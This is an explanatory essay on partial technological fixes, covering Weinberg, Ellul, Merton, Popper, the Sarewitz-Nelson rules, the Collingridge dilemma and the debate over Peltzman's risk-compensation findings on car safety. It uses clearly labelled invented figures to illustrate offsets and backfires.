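# Partial technological fixes: whether a technology's harms can be repaired from within, and what the record means for AI safety

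## What counts as a partial fix, and how to tell whether one worked

In 1921 Howard Scott, who later led the American movement Technocracy Inc., told a newspaper a story about streetcars to show that good engineering could make social measures unnecessary. Passengers crowded onto the open running boards of early streetcars, and they often fell off and hurt themselves. Laws, policing and public education did little to stop it. Engineers then built cars with closing doors and retracting steps, so passengers had nothing outside to stand on. *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) recounts how the movement kept printing the story on postcards and placards for eight decades. Scott told it as an advocate, and it includes no injury figures.

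The redesigned streetcar is a technological fix, a technical change meant to solve a problem with little or no change in how people behave or institutions work. The term comes from Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) asked for inventions that would either remove a social problem without changing anyone's attitudes or "so alter the problem as to make its resolution more feasible". His argument depends on how many decisions each remedy needs. A campaign for careful driving has to persuade every driver every day, while a safer car needs a decision from only a handful of manufacturers. He made the same point about contraception, where a woman has to decide to take the pill every day but to use an intrauterine device only once.

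A partial fix is a change that reduces some of a technology's harms while the technology stays in use. The closed streetcar qualifies because people kept riding streetcars, which could still run people over. Weinberg's favourite project, using nuclear plants to desalinate seawater, is a technological fix but not a partial fix in this sense, because a dry climate isn't a harm caused by a technology.

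Every partial fix rests on the reform thesis, the idea that people can repair a technology's harms by changing the technology, without giving it up. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul held the opposite view, the inseparability claim, that nobody can have a technology's good effects without its bad ones. No single success or failure settles whether the reform thesis is true, so it matters a good deal how one scores the individual cases.

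Byron Newberry notes in the encyclopedia entry *Technological Fix* that critics often use the term as an insult, for something that masks symptoms and leaves causes alone. Hight and Norbisrath (2021) argue in *The social nature of technology fixes* that the concept is value neutral and that much of the worry about fixes comes from misunderstanding it. The neutral sense is more useful here because it leaves open whether a fix worked.

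### Too little, offset, backfire

Someone who complains that a fix failed may mean that it does too little: it works as designed, but the harm is far bigger than the fix. Or the complaint may be that the benefit is offset, because side effects undo part of it. Or the fix may backfire, so that the side effects outweigh the benefit and total harm ends up higher than before. These are different faults, and one sum keeps them apart:

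net benefit = direct reduction in harm − what changed behaviour undoes − harm moved elsewhere − new harm created

The direct reduction is how much the fix would reduce harm if people behaved as before and nothing else changed. Changed behaviour includes risk compensation, where people take more risks because a safety measure has made each risk smaller.

*Risk risk tradeoffs* (2017) gives a forestry example of harm moved elsewhere, taken from the policy scholars John Graham and Jonathan Wiener. The United States stopped logging in large parts of the Pacific Northwest to protect the spotted owl, and cellulose came instead from less sustainable sources, such as Siberia and Brazilian eucalyptus plantations. This was a regulation rather than a device, but in both cases the harm moved elsewhere has to be subtracted from the benefit.

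New harm is harm that did not exist before the fix. Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* describes cheap water filters that use nanoparticles (particles up to 100 nanometres in size). These filters could give poor communities clean water, but the particles could escape from discarded filters and make the waste far more toxic.

Suppose engineers expect a car safety device to prevent 100 deaths a year (the figures here are invented). Drivers feel safer and take more risks, so 30 of those 100 people die anyway. Another 20 deaths shift to pedestrians, and the device itself kills 5 people, say by going off when it shouldn't. The net benefit is 100 − 30 − 20 − 5, or 45 lives a year. The offset is the share of the expected benefit that the side effects undo, here 55 out of 100, or 55 percent. A backfire is an offset above 100 percent. If riskier driving caused 80 deaths instead of 30,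 the offset would be 105 percent, and the device would increase deaths by five a year.

| Invented device | Direct reduction | Changed behaviour | Moved elsewhere | New harm | Net benefit | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does too little | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| Offset | 100 | 30 | 20 | 5 | 45 | 55% |
| Backfires | 100 | 80 | 20 | 5 | −5 | 105% |

The weak device in the top row has no side effects, but it saves fewer than a quarter as many lives as the partly offset one below it. So a low offset isn't in itself a reason to prefer a fix. The faults also call for different responses. A fix that does too little needs something stronger alongside it. When a fix is partly offset, it's worth looking for the cause, since a barrier between cars and pedestrians might prevent most of those 20 deaths. A device that backfires should come off the road until it has been redesigned.

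### Where the figures come from

In an April 1966 lecture, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg remarked that technological projects are fairly easy to judge because a Saturn V rocket either reaches orbit or blows up on the launching pad. Social problems are harder to judge because nobody can say exactly when, for example, the air is clean enough. A partial fix has to be judged in both ways. Anyone can see whether a streetcar door closes, but finding out whether closing doors have made a city's passengers safer requires counting injuries.

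The count can go wrong in several ways. A researcher who looks only at people inside cars would credit the invented device with saving 65 lives (100, less the 30 and the 5, assuming that it kills only occupants) and miss the pedestrian deaths. One who counts everyone would get the correct total of 45, but couldn't tell from it whether the device prevented many deaths but led to others, or prevented fewer and led to none, and so wouldn't know what to repair. Both also need an estimate of how many people would have died without the device. If deaths were already falling, perhaps because hospitals had improved, a before-and-after comparison would credit the device with lives the hospitals saved. A pedestrian killed by an overconfident driver could be counted as changed behaviour or as harm moved elsewhere, but should be counted only once.

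Subtracting the harm a fix causes from the harm it prevents also requires a common unit. Weighing owls saved against Siberian forest lost is harder than comparing numbers of deaths. Graham and Wiener therefore ask regulators to weigh the importance of the risk they are targeting against the risks they create in reducing it. This requires a judgement about values, and two honest people can judge differently.

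Even when all effects are measured in deaths, the total doesn't show who dies. The 20 pedestrians got nothing from the device. Johnston connects technological fixes with utilitarian ethics, which seeks the best overall consequences and can disfavour groups nobody had in mind as beneficiaries. A net benefit of 45 shows that the device reduced deaths, but not whether it was fair to pedestrians.

An assessment can also be biased against a fix. Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, agree that a serious study of a regulation has to count its secondary effects on risk as well as its primary ones, but they consider the usual practice skewed. One easy way to skew such a study is to look only for side harms. If the hypothetical device also saved ten cyclists, those lives should be counted as a benefit.

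### Compared with what

The device works in the sense that it saves a net 45 lives compared with having no device. But if a government could have saved a net 70 lives by spending the same money on a different fix, choosing this device means 25 more people die.

Whether a cigarette filter counts as a successful partial fix depends on what it is compared with. According to Johnston, Weinberg thought filters were obviously better than laws or health campaigns that try to make smokers quit. If, to use another invented figure, a filter removes a fifth of the harm of smoking and people smoke no more than before, it is better than no filter but much worse than giving up cigarettes, because four-fifths of the harm remains. Assuming that quitting removes all the harm, the filter does more than a campaign that gets one smoker in ten to quit for good, but less than a campaign that gets one in three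 to quit.

Critics of technological fixes tend to compare them with a complete cure, and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni objected to this in 1968. Newberry reports that Etzioni thought society was often choosing "between treatment of symptoms and no treatment at all", because deep social problems resist transformation and people disagree bitterly about which transformation to attempt. His objection is reasonable. A partial fix shouldn't be rejected in favor of a cure that nobody will carry out, since that cure helps no one.

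But a fix can also change which alternatives people pursue. Newberry mentions the worry that nuclear deterrence, which Weinberg counted as a technological fix for war, weakens people's resolve to use diplomacy to settle the conflicts that lead to war. The filter raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A smoker who would otherwise have quit, but switches to filtered cigarettes because they seem safe enough, is worse off for the invention. The right comparison is therefore with what would have happened without the fix, which is often the hardest thing to know.

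An assessment of a partial fix should also count the losses from giving the technology up. People who stop driving make some journeys by other means, which have their own accidents, and don't make other journeys at all. Cigarettes are an unusually simple case because most people would consider the loss from abandoning them small. The loss would be greater for streetcars and for most of the technologies people argue about repairing.

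### Why the side effects come as a surprise

If engineers could always foresee the harms that offset a fix's benefits, they would design around them. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, an essay on why people who act with a purpose so often get results they did not expect. He noted that unanticipated results aren't necessarily undesirable, and he named five sources of them.

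Merton lists ignorance first, and he meant more by it than laziness. The knowledge people need may not exist, or finding it may take time and effort they need for other things, so they act on what they know.

The next cause is error. People misjudge the situation, choose the wrong action, or carry out the right one badly. Merton thought habit was an especially common source of error, because people assume that what worked before will work again in changed circumstances. An engineer makes this assumption when using the way people drove before they had a device to estimate how many lives it will save. The figure of 100 in the invented example is a forecast of that kind.

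Merton calls the third source the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that someone wants the direct result so much that they don't consider the others. This has happened often in the history of technological fixes. *The Future for Fixing* (Johnston, 2020) says that fixes typically focus on an immediate and local issue, and typically involve identifying the people who will benefit while neglecting potential harms and costs to others.

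Basic values can have the same effect, because people who feel that their principles demand an action may not ask about its consequences. Merton took his example from Max Weber. Protestants who worked hard and lived plainly out of religious duty became wealthy, and their wealth gradually led them to give up plain living. A safety engineer could similarly be so sure that protecting people is right that it seems tasteless to ask whether the protection also kills some of them.

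The last source is the self-defeating prediction, a public forecast that proves false because of how people respond to it. Merton's example was Marx's prediction that workers would grow more miserable, which helped to spur the labour organisation that made it less true. If drivers are told that a new car will keep them safe in any crash, some may drive in a way that makes the promise false.

These sources differ in whether anyone could have foreseen the effects, a distinction that Merton's word "unanticipated" tends to obscure. Some effects were impossible to foresee. Around 1930, chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons as a safe replacement for refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the argument that these gases would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere only in 1974. A review panel in 1930 could not have predicted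 this, because nobody yet knew the chemistry.

Other effects are obvious from the start. Weinberg described how American cities had dealt with water shortages by building aqueducts, which in his words meant "stealing water" from people too poor or too weak to prevent it. Everyone involved knew where the water came from, but the loss went uncounted because the people who lost the water had no say.

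Many cases fall in between, where the effect could have been measured but nobody measured it. Critics of better street lighting said that it only drives crime into darker streets. Etzioni replied that no one knew where the criminals went, only that crime had fallen under the new lamps. This is a fair reply to confident critics but a weaker defence of street lighting than it looks, because some crime may have moved even though nobody measured it. A city could have checked by comparing crime in the neighbouring streets before and after the lamps were installed.

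A death counts the same in the total whether or not anyone foresaw it, but foreseen and unforeseen harms need different remedies. Brookings recommends studying unwanted effects first and giving the people who will live with a fix a say long before it is finished. That would have helped the farmers upstream of the aqueduct, and it might have forced a decision on street lighting. It would not have prevented the harm from chlorofluorocarbons. The only protection against an unforeseen effect like that is to keep monitoring the fix once it is in use and to be able to remove it.

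## The arguments for and against repairing a technology from within

Alvin Weinberg argued for technological fixes in 1966 because he thought people were hard to persuade. In his view, a social problem exists because many individuals behave in ways that harm society. The traditional remedy is to get each of them to give up something now for a later benefit to society, and most people won't. A technical change can work without requiring them to change their habits. In his words, "If people want more water, one gets them more water". He therefore expected a technical remedy to bring relief sooner where engineers could turn a social problem into a technical one.

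Weinberg claimed two large successes for this approach. The first was mass production, which he thought yielded enough goods to go round even with unfair distribution, whereas Marxists had wanted to end poverty by abolishing profit. The second was the hydrogen bomb. He argued that it made peace depend only on leaders wanting to stay alive, and no longer on making people good, as Christians had tried to do. In the lecture version, he guessed that anyone who ordered a launch would have about a 50 percent chance of dying as a result.

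Weinberg's treatment of water shows in more detail how he turned a social dispute, over whether Californians ought to have green lawns, into a question of whether engineers could build a cheap enough still. Distilling 1,000 gallons of fresh water from the sea takes at least 3 kilowatt-hours of energy. Weinberg assumed that very large reactors would eventually supply electricity at 0.15 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the energy would cost at least half a cent. Cities such as Los Angeles were paying 20 to 25 cents for the same amount of water. That left about 19 cents for the stills, the pipes and the energy that any real plant wastes, and he thought engineers could keep within that limit.

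Weinberg expected huge desalting plants on dry coasts within ten to twenty years, and later expanded the idea into nuclear complexes that would also make fertilizer and chemicals. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, records that the Johnson administration did not pursue the scheme. Richard Meier, a planner whose earlier work had influenced Weinberg, said that previous industrial complexes of this kind had been "dismal failures" because their designers ignored laws, customs, education and marketing. The designers still had to solve these social problems before anyone could live and work there.

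Weinberg's most awkward example came from the Watts riots of August 1965, which followed harsh police treatment of a Black motorist in Los Angeles. Johnston reports that two days after the riots ended, Weinberg wrote to an adviser of President Johnson suggesting air conditioners for slum housing, because riots seemed to come in the hottest weather. He put the cost at $40 million for some 150,000 dwellings. He hoped air conditioning would make riots less likely for long enough that "more profound social changes" could take effect, though he didn't think it would cure poverty or racism. By the time he published his essay, he was calling the idea fanciful.

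Weinberg knew that technological fixes were weak in the long run. He called them "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold for a while but a disturbance can upset them, and said that they tend "to replace one social problem with another". His main example was the peace that rested on hydrogen bombs, which he proposed to steady with another fix, civil defence. At the end of the essay he listed the complaints of social engineers, his term for people who try to change behaviour through law, education and morals. One was that technological fixes "create new problems as they solve old ones". He granted that these critics were right and that technology would never replace their work, and claimed only that it would give them more options and more time.

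The sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer replied to Weinberg nearly a decade later. According to Johnston, they agreed that safer cars and polio vaccine made sense but thought it naive to treat poverty the same way. They also complained that Weinberg dealt mainly with problems that earlier technological fixes had caused. That is a fair complaint about someone who claims to have a remedy for poverty and war, but it does little to weaken the case for partial fixes, which are meant only to repair the harm that a technology causes.

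Weinberg answered that social fixes have side effects too, and that they go wrong more badly because they address the root of the problem. In a 1973 speech, he gave Marxism and the strains on the United States Constitution as examples. Two examples can't show which kind of remedy goes wrong more often, but anyone who rejects a partial fix for its side effects should also consider the alternative's side effects.

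### Small steps that people can take back

Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) gives a better reason than speed for repairing things bit by bit, in its defence of what he called piecemeal social engineering. Popper was writing about institutions rather than machines, and he used "social engineering" approvingly, whereas Weinberg used it for the slow process he hoped to avoid.

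Popper's reformer picks a definite evil, such as unemployment, and changes one institution to reduce it. If the change goes wrong, the damage is limited and people can undo it. They also have a fair chance of tracing the bad result to its cause, because little else has changed. Someone who rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint changes so much at once that nobody can tell which change did the harm. Popper added that such a project needs concentrated power, and that powerful people tend to silence complaints they might have learned from.

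The argument also applies quite well to machines. A manufacturer that fits a new steering column to one model can compare injuries in that model with injuries in last year's version. If drivers get hurt more often, it can go back to the old column. The manufacturer doesn't have to know in advance whether the new column will reduce injuries, which is a great advantage because engineers are often wrong.

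But the argument works only if errors show up soon, someone can trace them, and people can still reverse course. Chlorofluorocarbons failed the first condition, since more than forty years passed before anyone knew there was an error to correct. Small steps also can't reach every solution. A company can improve the cigarette every year without ever getting people to stop smoking, and each improvement may make smoking easier to defend.

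### Which problems a fix can solve

Weinberg and Popper give general reasons to try a fix. In a 2008 *Nature* article, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson tried to say in advance when one would work. They compared vaccinating children with teaching them to read. Society values both and researchers have studied both at length, but vaccination has improved far more than the teaching of reading. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* and a blog post that shares the *Nature* article's title, *Three rules for technological fixes*, set out the three rules Sarewitz and Nelson drew from this contrast.

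One rule is that the technology must largely embody the cause and effect that connect the problem to its solution. A vaccine itself contains almost everything required to prevent the disease, so it works reliably even in what Sarewitz and Nelson called "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". The results of a reading scheme depend much more on the teacher, the class and the child, so a method that succeeds in one school may disappoint in another.

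Another rule is that people must be able to judge the effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Vaccines have met moral and practical opposition since they first appeared, but it is hard to deny for long that vaccinated children catch the disease less often. This lets doctors, parents, schools and insurance companies work together without first settling their other disagreements. No method of teaching reading has won that kind of agreement. Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that reading instruction had become more effective over a century.

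The remaining rule is that research helps most when it improves a standardized technical core that already exists. People found the first vaccine more than two centuries ago through trial and error guided by folk wisdom, and researchers have improved on it ever since. Teachers have no such core to improve. The slide deck *The uneven evolution of human know how* lists education among the technologies with a "weak core" and warns that tight routines often make this kind of work worse.

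Among Weinberg's own examples, the intrauterine device meets all of these rules because it prevents conception by itself, a doctor can tell whether it has worked, and manufacturers have a standard object to improve. Air conditioning in Watts fails the rule about cause and effect, because heat was at most a small part of why people rioted. The hydrogen bomb fails the rule about criteria. No large nuclear war has happened, but nobody can rerun the Cold War without the bomb to find out whether it prevented one.

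Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither sufficient nor necessary for progress. Invention is too uncertain for meeting the rules to guarantee progress. A technology can also advance while breaking at least two of them, as when Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery with no body of theory behind him and no standard core to improve. They prefer to use the rules to screen out poor bets.

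To build the screen, Almudi and colleagues have experts score each technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, then combine the three scores into one. They require that a higher score on any rule never lowers the total, that all three rules count equally, and that a zero on any rule makes the total zero. Multiplying the scores satisfies these conditions. A technology that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets a total of 0.36, but changing the 0.5 to 0 makes the total 0. Letting a single zero rule out a technology fits poorly with their own counterexample, because an expert who scored Volta's work at zero for having no technical core would have ruled out the battery.

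A larger gap in the rules is that they help to predict whether a fix will directly reduce the harm it targets, but leave out whatever offsets that reduction. Chlorofluorocarbons would have easily passed the rules. They replaced the poisonous refrigerants that were the problem, anyone could see that they weren't poisonous, and refrigeration already had a standard core. A fix can also pass the rules and do too little. Sarewitz and Nelson used them to favour research on machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air over research on low-emission energy. Such a machine acts on the gas itself, and engineers can measure what it captures, but it might still capture only a tiny share of the world's emissions.

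### Ellul's case against repair

Jacques Ellul thought that a fix which did its job perfectly would still bring new harms with it. The New Atlantis (2014) describes a conference in Santa Barbara, California, in March 1962, where the editors of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* gathered some two dozen experts for a week to discuss technology. The journal *Technology and Culture* published papers from it later that year, among them Ellul's "The Technological Order". He made four claims there about technical progress:

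1. It always has a price.
2. It raises more problems than it solves.
3. Its harmful effects are inseparable from its useful ones.
4. It always has effects that nobody can foresee.

Ellul used "technical" to refer to what he called technique, which covers much more than machines. *The Sociology of Technique* defines it as the rational methodology for attaining an organisation's goals as efficiently as possible. *Technique and Control* counts organisational practices and habits of mind as technique alongside physical devices. A speed limit that officials choose from accident statistics is therefore technique, just as an airbag is. Weinberg cared a great deal about the choice between changing the machine and changing the people, but for Ellul this was often a choice between two kinds of technique.

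Ellul's readers can conclude from these propositions that repair only extends the system. The car, for example, brought pollution, congestion and urban sprawl, and engineers and officials respond with exhaust controls, traffic signals and new roads. These repairs are also technical progress, so they have their own drawbacks, new problems and unforeseen effects, which people then address by technical means as well. The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* describes technique as a system so tightly linked that changing any element affects the whole, so a repair in one place can cause trouble somewhere quite different. Because nobody can separate the harmful effects from the useful ones, the repairs never end, and each round makes people depend on more machines, rules and experts.

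Ellul's argument also relies heavily on two further assumptions. One is that people always answer a technical problem with more technique. They often do, but they can also put up with the problem or give up the thing that causes it, as smokers do when they quit. The other is that a larger technical system is a worse one. Ellul believed this because he thought people lose their freedom as they adapt to the system. Someone who values a long and comfortable life more than freedom could accept all four propositions and still want the repairs to continue.

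### What would count against the four propositions

The claim that progress always has a price is hard to refute because almost anything can count as a price. If a new device harms nobody and saves money, a critic can still point to a lost skill or a vanished custom. Refuting the claim would require an innovation that took nothing from anyone, and it's doubtful that one exists, so the claim is close to a truism. People buy bread because it is worth more to them than the money, and a technology can likewise be worth more than what is lost by adopting it, while giving one up also means losing something.

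The claim that a repair creates "more problems than it solves" is better judged by harm than by the number of problems, because nobody has a rule for what counts as one problem. The claim can be true without being worrying, since total harm can fall even as the number of problems rises. In an invented example, a repair removes a problem causing 100 units of harm and creates two that cause 10 units each. The number of problems doubles, but harm falls to 20 units, so the new problems offset 20 percent of the repair's benefit. If engineers then repair both new problems with the same success, there are four problems and only 4 units of harm. If each new problem instead causes 60 percent as much harm as the one it replaces, total harm rises to 120 units after the first round of repairs and 144 after the second.

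So a chain of repairs makes matters worse only if the repairs tend to backfire. In his later book *The Technological Bluff*, Ellul claimed that the new problems are larger as well as more numerous. This claim can be tested, and a record of fixes whose new problems cancelled only a modest part of the benefit would count against it.

The reform thesis depends most on the inseparability claim being false. A repair would count against that claim if it removed a harm, kept the technology in use and caused no comparable harm elsewhere. The closed streetcar looks like such a repair. A follower of Ellul might reply that the danger has moved to people outside the streetcar, which anyone with injury records could check. He might instead reply that the harm hasn't appeared yet, but no one can refute that, because he can say the same thing in another fifty years. He might also say that the real harm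 is the passengers' dependence on streetcars. That may be a serious point, but it concerns a different harm from the injuries that the doors prevent.

Whether a technology can be repaired from within depends partly on whether its harm and its benefit come from the same property. A streetcar doesn't need passengers hanging off its side in order to move, so engineers could remove the running boards. The poisonous refrigerants of the 1920s didn't need to be poisonous to cool food. The hydrogen bomb, however, deters people because it would kill millions of them, so a harmless version would deter no one. Cars are a mixed case, since the speed that gets drivers to work also makes crashes deadly, but the dirty exhaust has no benefit. Inseparability therefore looks wrong as a claim about all technical progress, but it does describe some harms, which no repair can remove without removing the benefit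 too.

Nobody can refute the remaining proposition, that every technology has unforeseeable effects, because an effect that has not appeared yet may appear later. Chlorofluorocarbons are good evidence that such effects can be serious. But Ellul's argument requires them to be mostly bad, and as Merton pointed out, unanticipated results aren't necessarily undesirable. Abandoning a technology that millions of people rely on would also have unforeseeable effects, so the proposition is a reason for caution about both keeping a technology and giving it up.

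Theodore Kaczynski used a version of the argument against reform to justify murder. His bombs killed three people and injured 23 others in the United States between 1978 and 1995. In *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), a peer-reviewed article in *Bioethics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen objects that Kaczynski counted technology's harms but discounted its benefits.

### Whether Ellul leaves people any choice

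Critics have often accused Ellul of determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic whatever people want. He wrote much that they can cite. *Technique and Control* quotes him as writing that technology "ultimately depends only on itself" and "maps its own route". *Technological Bluff*, the Acton Institute's review of his later book, reports his view that it is a myth that we can choose to use technique rightly.

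The history of particular technologies doesn't fit this well. *Technique and Control*, which is mostly sympathetic to Ellul, says that he tends to play down how much governments and businesses drive innovation. Its main example is the computer. The Allies wanted faster ballistic calculations for artillery during the Second World War, and American military money later paid for the network that became the internet. The chapter also cites Elizabeth Eisenstein's history of the printing press, in which printers, churches, states and scholars all used the press for their own purposes. If people with money and power steer technology, other people can try to redirect it.

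Ellul's defenders reply that he was warning of what will happen if nobody resists. *Coming to Grips with Ellul* (2006) quotes the commentator Menninger, who says that Ellul wanted "to recall to us our responsibility for ourselves as human beings". The defence is reasonable, since there is little point in warning people who can't do anything. But if people can resist the system, they may also be able to change it, and Ellul then needs a separate reason to think their changes will fail. *Coming to Grips with Ellul* notes that he offers no solution anywhere in the book it discusses.

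But he has a separate reason, the inseparability claim itself. A person can be free to drink a bottle of whisky or leave it alone without being free to drink it and stay sober. In the same way, people might be free to keep or abandon a technology but not to keep only its good effects. So the charge of determinism, even if it's correct, doesn't settle whether repair works. That depends on whether particular harms can be separated from particular benefits.

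### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge explained why so many repairs come late or fail without supposing that technology has a will of its own. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that when a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology has spread so widely that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

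Removing a technology's harm gets more expensive over time because people design other things around the technology. In 1930, dropping chlorofluorocarbons would have taken a chemist only some more laboratory work. By 1974, manufacturers had designed refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans to use them, and factories and jobs depended on those products. The harm can still be separable from the benefit in such cases, but separating them costs far more than it would have at the start.

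Better forecasting would ease the dilemma, but Collingridge doubted that anyone could forecast a technology's social effects well enough. He recommended choosing technologies that people can still correct cheaply after they discover a mistake. Suppose that a safer design costs an extra $10 million today, while replacing the original design later would cost $150 million, and leave aside any harm done in the meantime. Paying now is worthwhile if the chance that the original proves harmful is more than one in fifteen. Early on, nobody can tell whether that chance is one in ten or one in a hundred, so nobody knows whether to pay. If engineers make the part easy to swap, so that replacing it later costs only $10 million, waiting is never more expensive, and the decision no longer depends on the unknown probability.

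Popper gave similar advice, but he assumed that people could take back a small step. Collingridge pointed out that the step gets harder to take back as time passes, and that designers have some control over how much harder. In practice, the harm that matters may come before the replacement does, and some harms, such as deaths, can't be undone. The dilemma also doesn't always apply, because people sometimes know about a harm early and go ahead anyway. American companies suspended sales of leaded petrol in 1925, after workers making the additive had died of lead poisoning, and resumed them in 1926.

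A partial fix is itself a technology, so the same dilemma applies to it. A new safety device begins as an optional extra that a carmaker can drop at little cost. By the time researchers have enough crash data to learn how drivers behave with it, nearly every car may have it.

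## When people respond to safety by taking more risk or using more

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of how American drivers had responded to safer cars. In the mid to late 1960s the US government had made carmakers fit several safety devices. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) lists seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy, a windshield that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths.

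His explanation starts with a driver who wants to arrive both quickly and safely. Driving fast and following the next car closely save time but make a crash more likely. A seat belt makes a crash less likely to kill the driver, so each minute he saves this way adds less to his risk of death, and he may decide to save a few more. This is called risk compensation, and it can happen even when the driver judges the danger correctly. He gets home earlier and may be no more likely to die than he was without the belt. But a pedestrian he hits isn't protected by the belt and doesn't benefit from the time he saves.

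To find out whether this had happened, Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the rules. He fitted an equation to American road deaths from 1947 to 1965, relating the death rate to income, alcohol consumption, driving speed, the share of young people in the driving-age population, the cost of an accident and a time trend. He then used the equation to predict the death rate from 1966 to 1972, and the actual rate was close to the prediction. Fewer car occupants died than he would have expected without the rules, but more pedestrians did, and drivers had more nonfatal accidents.

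Suppose that 120 people would have died without the devices and that engineering studies predicted 100 deaths with them. Peltzman in effect found 120 deaths with them, an offset of about 100 percent. He attributed this partly to riskier driving, but he also argued that car buyers would have paid for some safety devices without a law. Those devices would still protect drivers, so even if Peltzman was right that the rules saved nobody, seat belts could still have saved lives. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, he claimed only that the evidence fitted some increase in risk-taking by drivers.

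### What later studies of drivers found

*Business Week* covered Peltzman's work at length in June 1975, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), and other researchers soon checked it. Much of their criticism concerned his prediction. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* describes a reconstruction of his time-series equations that proved unstable. An unstable equation may fit the past well, but small changes in the data change its results a lot. This makes it a poor guide to how many people would have died after 1965, the number on which Peltzman's finding depends. The results of his comparisons between states, which might have offered some support, conflicted with the time-series results on important factors.

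Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had grouped motorcyclists' deaths with other deaths outside cars. Motorcycling was growing quickly in those years, so more motorcyclists would have died even if car drivers had not changed their habits. Robertson separated cars and motorcycles in the model and removed some measures he thought misleading. The revised model showed that regulation had reduced deaths.

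Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, compared vehicles that met the federal standards with vehicles that didn't, which is a more direct test than extending a trend. He used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978, allowed for each vehicle's type and age, and estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths. About 188,000 people died on American roads in those four years, so deaths would have been roughly 20 percent higher without the standards. The engineering studies had implied a similar figure. The match is partly luck, because more cars had the devices by then, but it makes a large offset from riskier driving unlikely. The regulated vehicles also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas riskier driving should have produced more. Owners of newer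 cars may differ from other drivers in ways the data missed, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it's better evidence than Peltzman's.

Economists who later reanalyzed the data also found a smaller effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers offset some of the benefit, but that the devices' direct effects seemed to "swamp" this response. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

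Seat-belt laws allow a cleaner test, because American states passed them at different times. Angry Bear's blog post *Peltzman Effect* cites a 2003 study of these laws by the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav as evidence against Peltzman. Cohen and Einav compared belt use and deaths across states, allowing for the possibility that people wear belts more where the roads are dangerous. They found that belt use reduced deaths overall, with no significant sign that it made people drive more carelessly. But the reduction was much smaller than the estimate used by the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A shortfall like that can occur without risk compensation. For example, the most reckless drivers may ignore the law, so the people it persuades to wear belts are mostly those who seldom crash.

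In 2015 NHTSA estimated that vehicle safety technologies had saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, but this estimate is of little use for judging risk compensation. For devices that protect people in a crash, such as belts, the agency starts with the crashes that happened and works out how many more people would have died in them without the device. If belts led to extra crashes, the method would count the lives belts saved in those crashes without subtracting the people the crashes killed. Crash tests also can't show risk compensation, because they don't measure whether people drive faster in safer cars. Their results can also reflect several changes at once. The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Study Confirms New Cars Are Safer, Regulations Not a Scam* (2018) reports that the agency credited newer cars' good results mainly to better safety systems, but points out that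 a 2015 Corolla also weighs about 400 pounds more than a 1998 one.

In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman has since called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it today to redo it. He still defends the idea that people offset some of the benefit of safety rules, and says the remaining argument is about how much they do so in particular cases. He says he never advised anyone not to wear a seat belt.

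### Racing drivers, and how large the offset is

The best evidence that drivers take more risks in safer cars comes from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Researchers have a record of every NASCAR crash and its circumstances, which they rarely have for ordinary roads. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found in 2007 that drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. Adam Pope and Robert Tollison studied a head-and-neck restraint that NASCAR had made compulsory. They concluded in 2010 that it had "almost completely eliminated serious driver injury" while increasing the number of accidents per race, according to the Fraser Institute.

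People often cite this result in support of Peltzman, but it supports only half of his argument. The drivers did take more risks and have more accidents. But each accident had become much less harmful, and hardly any serious injuries were left, so if the harm that matters is serious injury to drivers, the extra risk-taking must have offset little of the safety gain. A full account would also include the cars wrecked in the extra accidents and any danger to other people.

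The economist Philip Trammell, in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), explains why racing drivers respond more to safety improvements than commuters do. Going slightly faster can make a racing driver much more likely to win, while a commuter saves only a few minutes and may be fined for speeding.

For the American car-safety rules, the better studies put the offset well below 100 percent, and several found no detectable offset. Drivers can still compensate for changes in risk, however. Trammell repeats a well-known thought experiment in which a government bans seat belts and fits every steering wheel with a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest. Drivers would obviously slow down. He also notes that compensation may take years to appear, because people need time to notice that cars have become safer and to change their habits. A study that compares the year before a rule with the year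 after could miss it.

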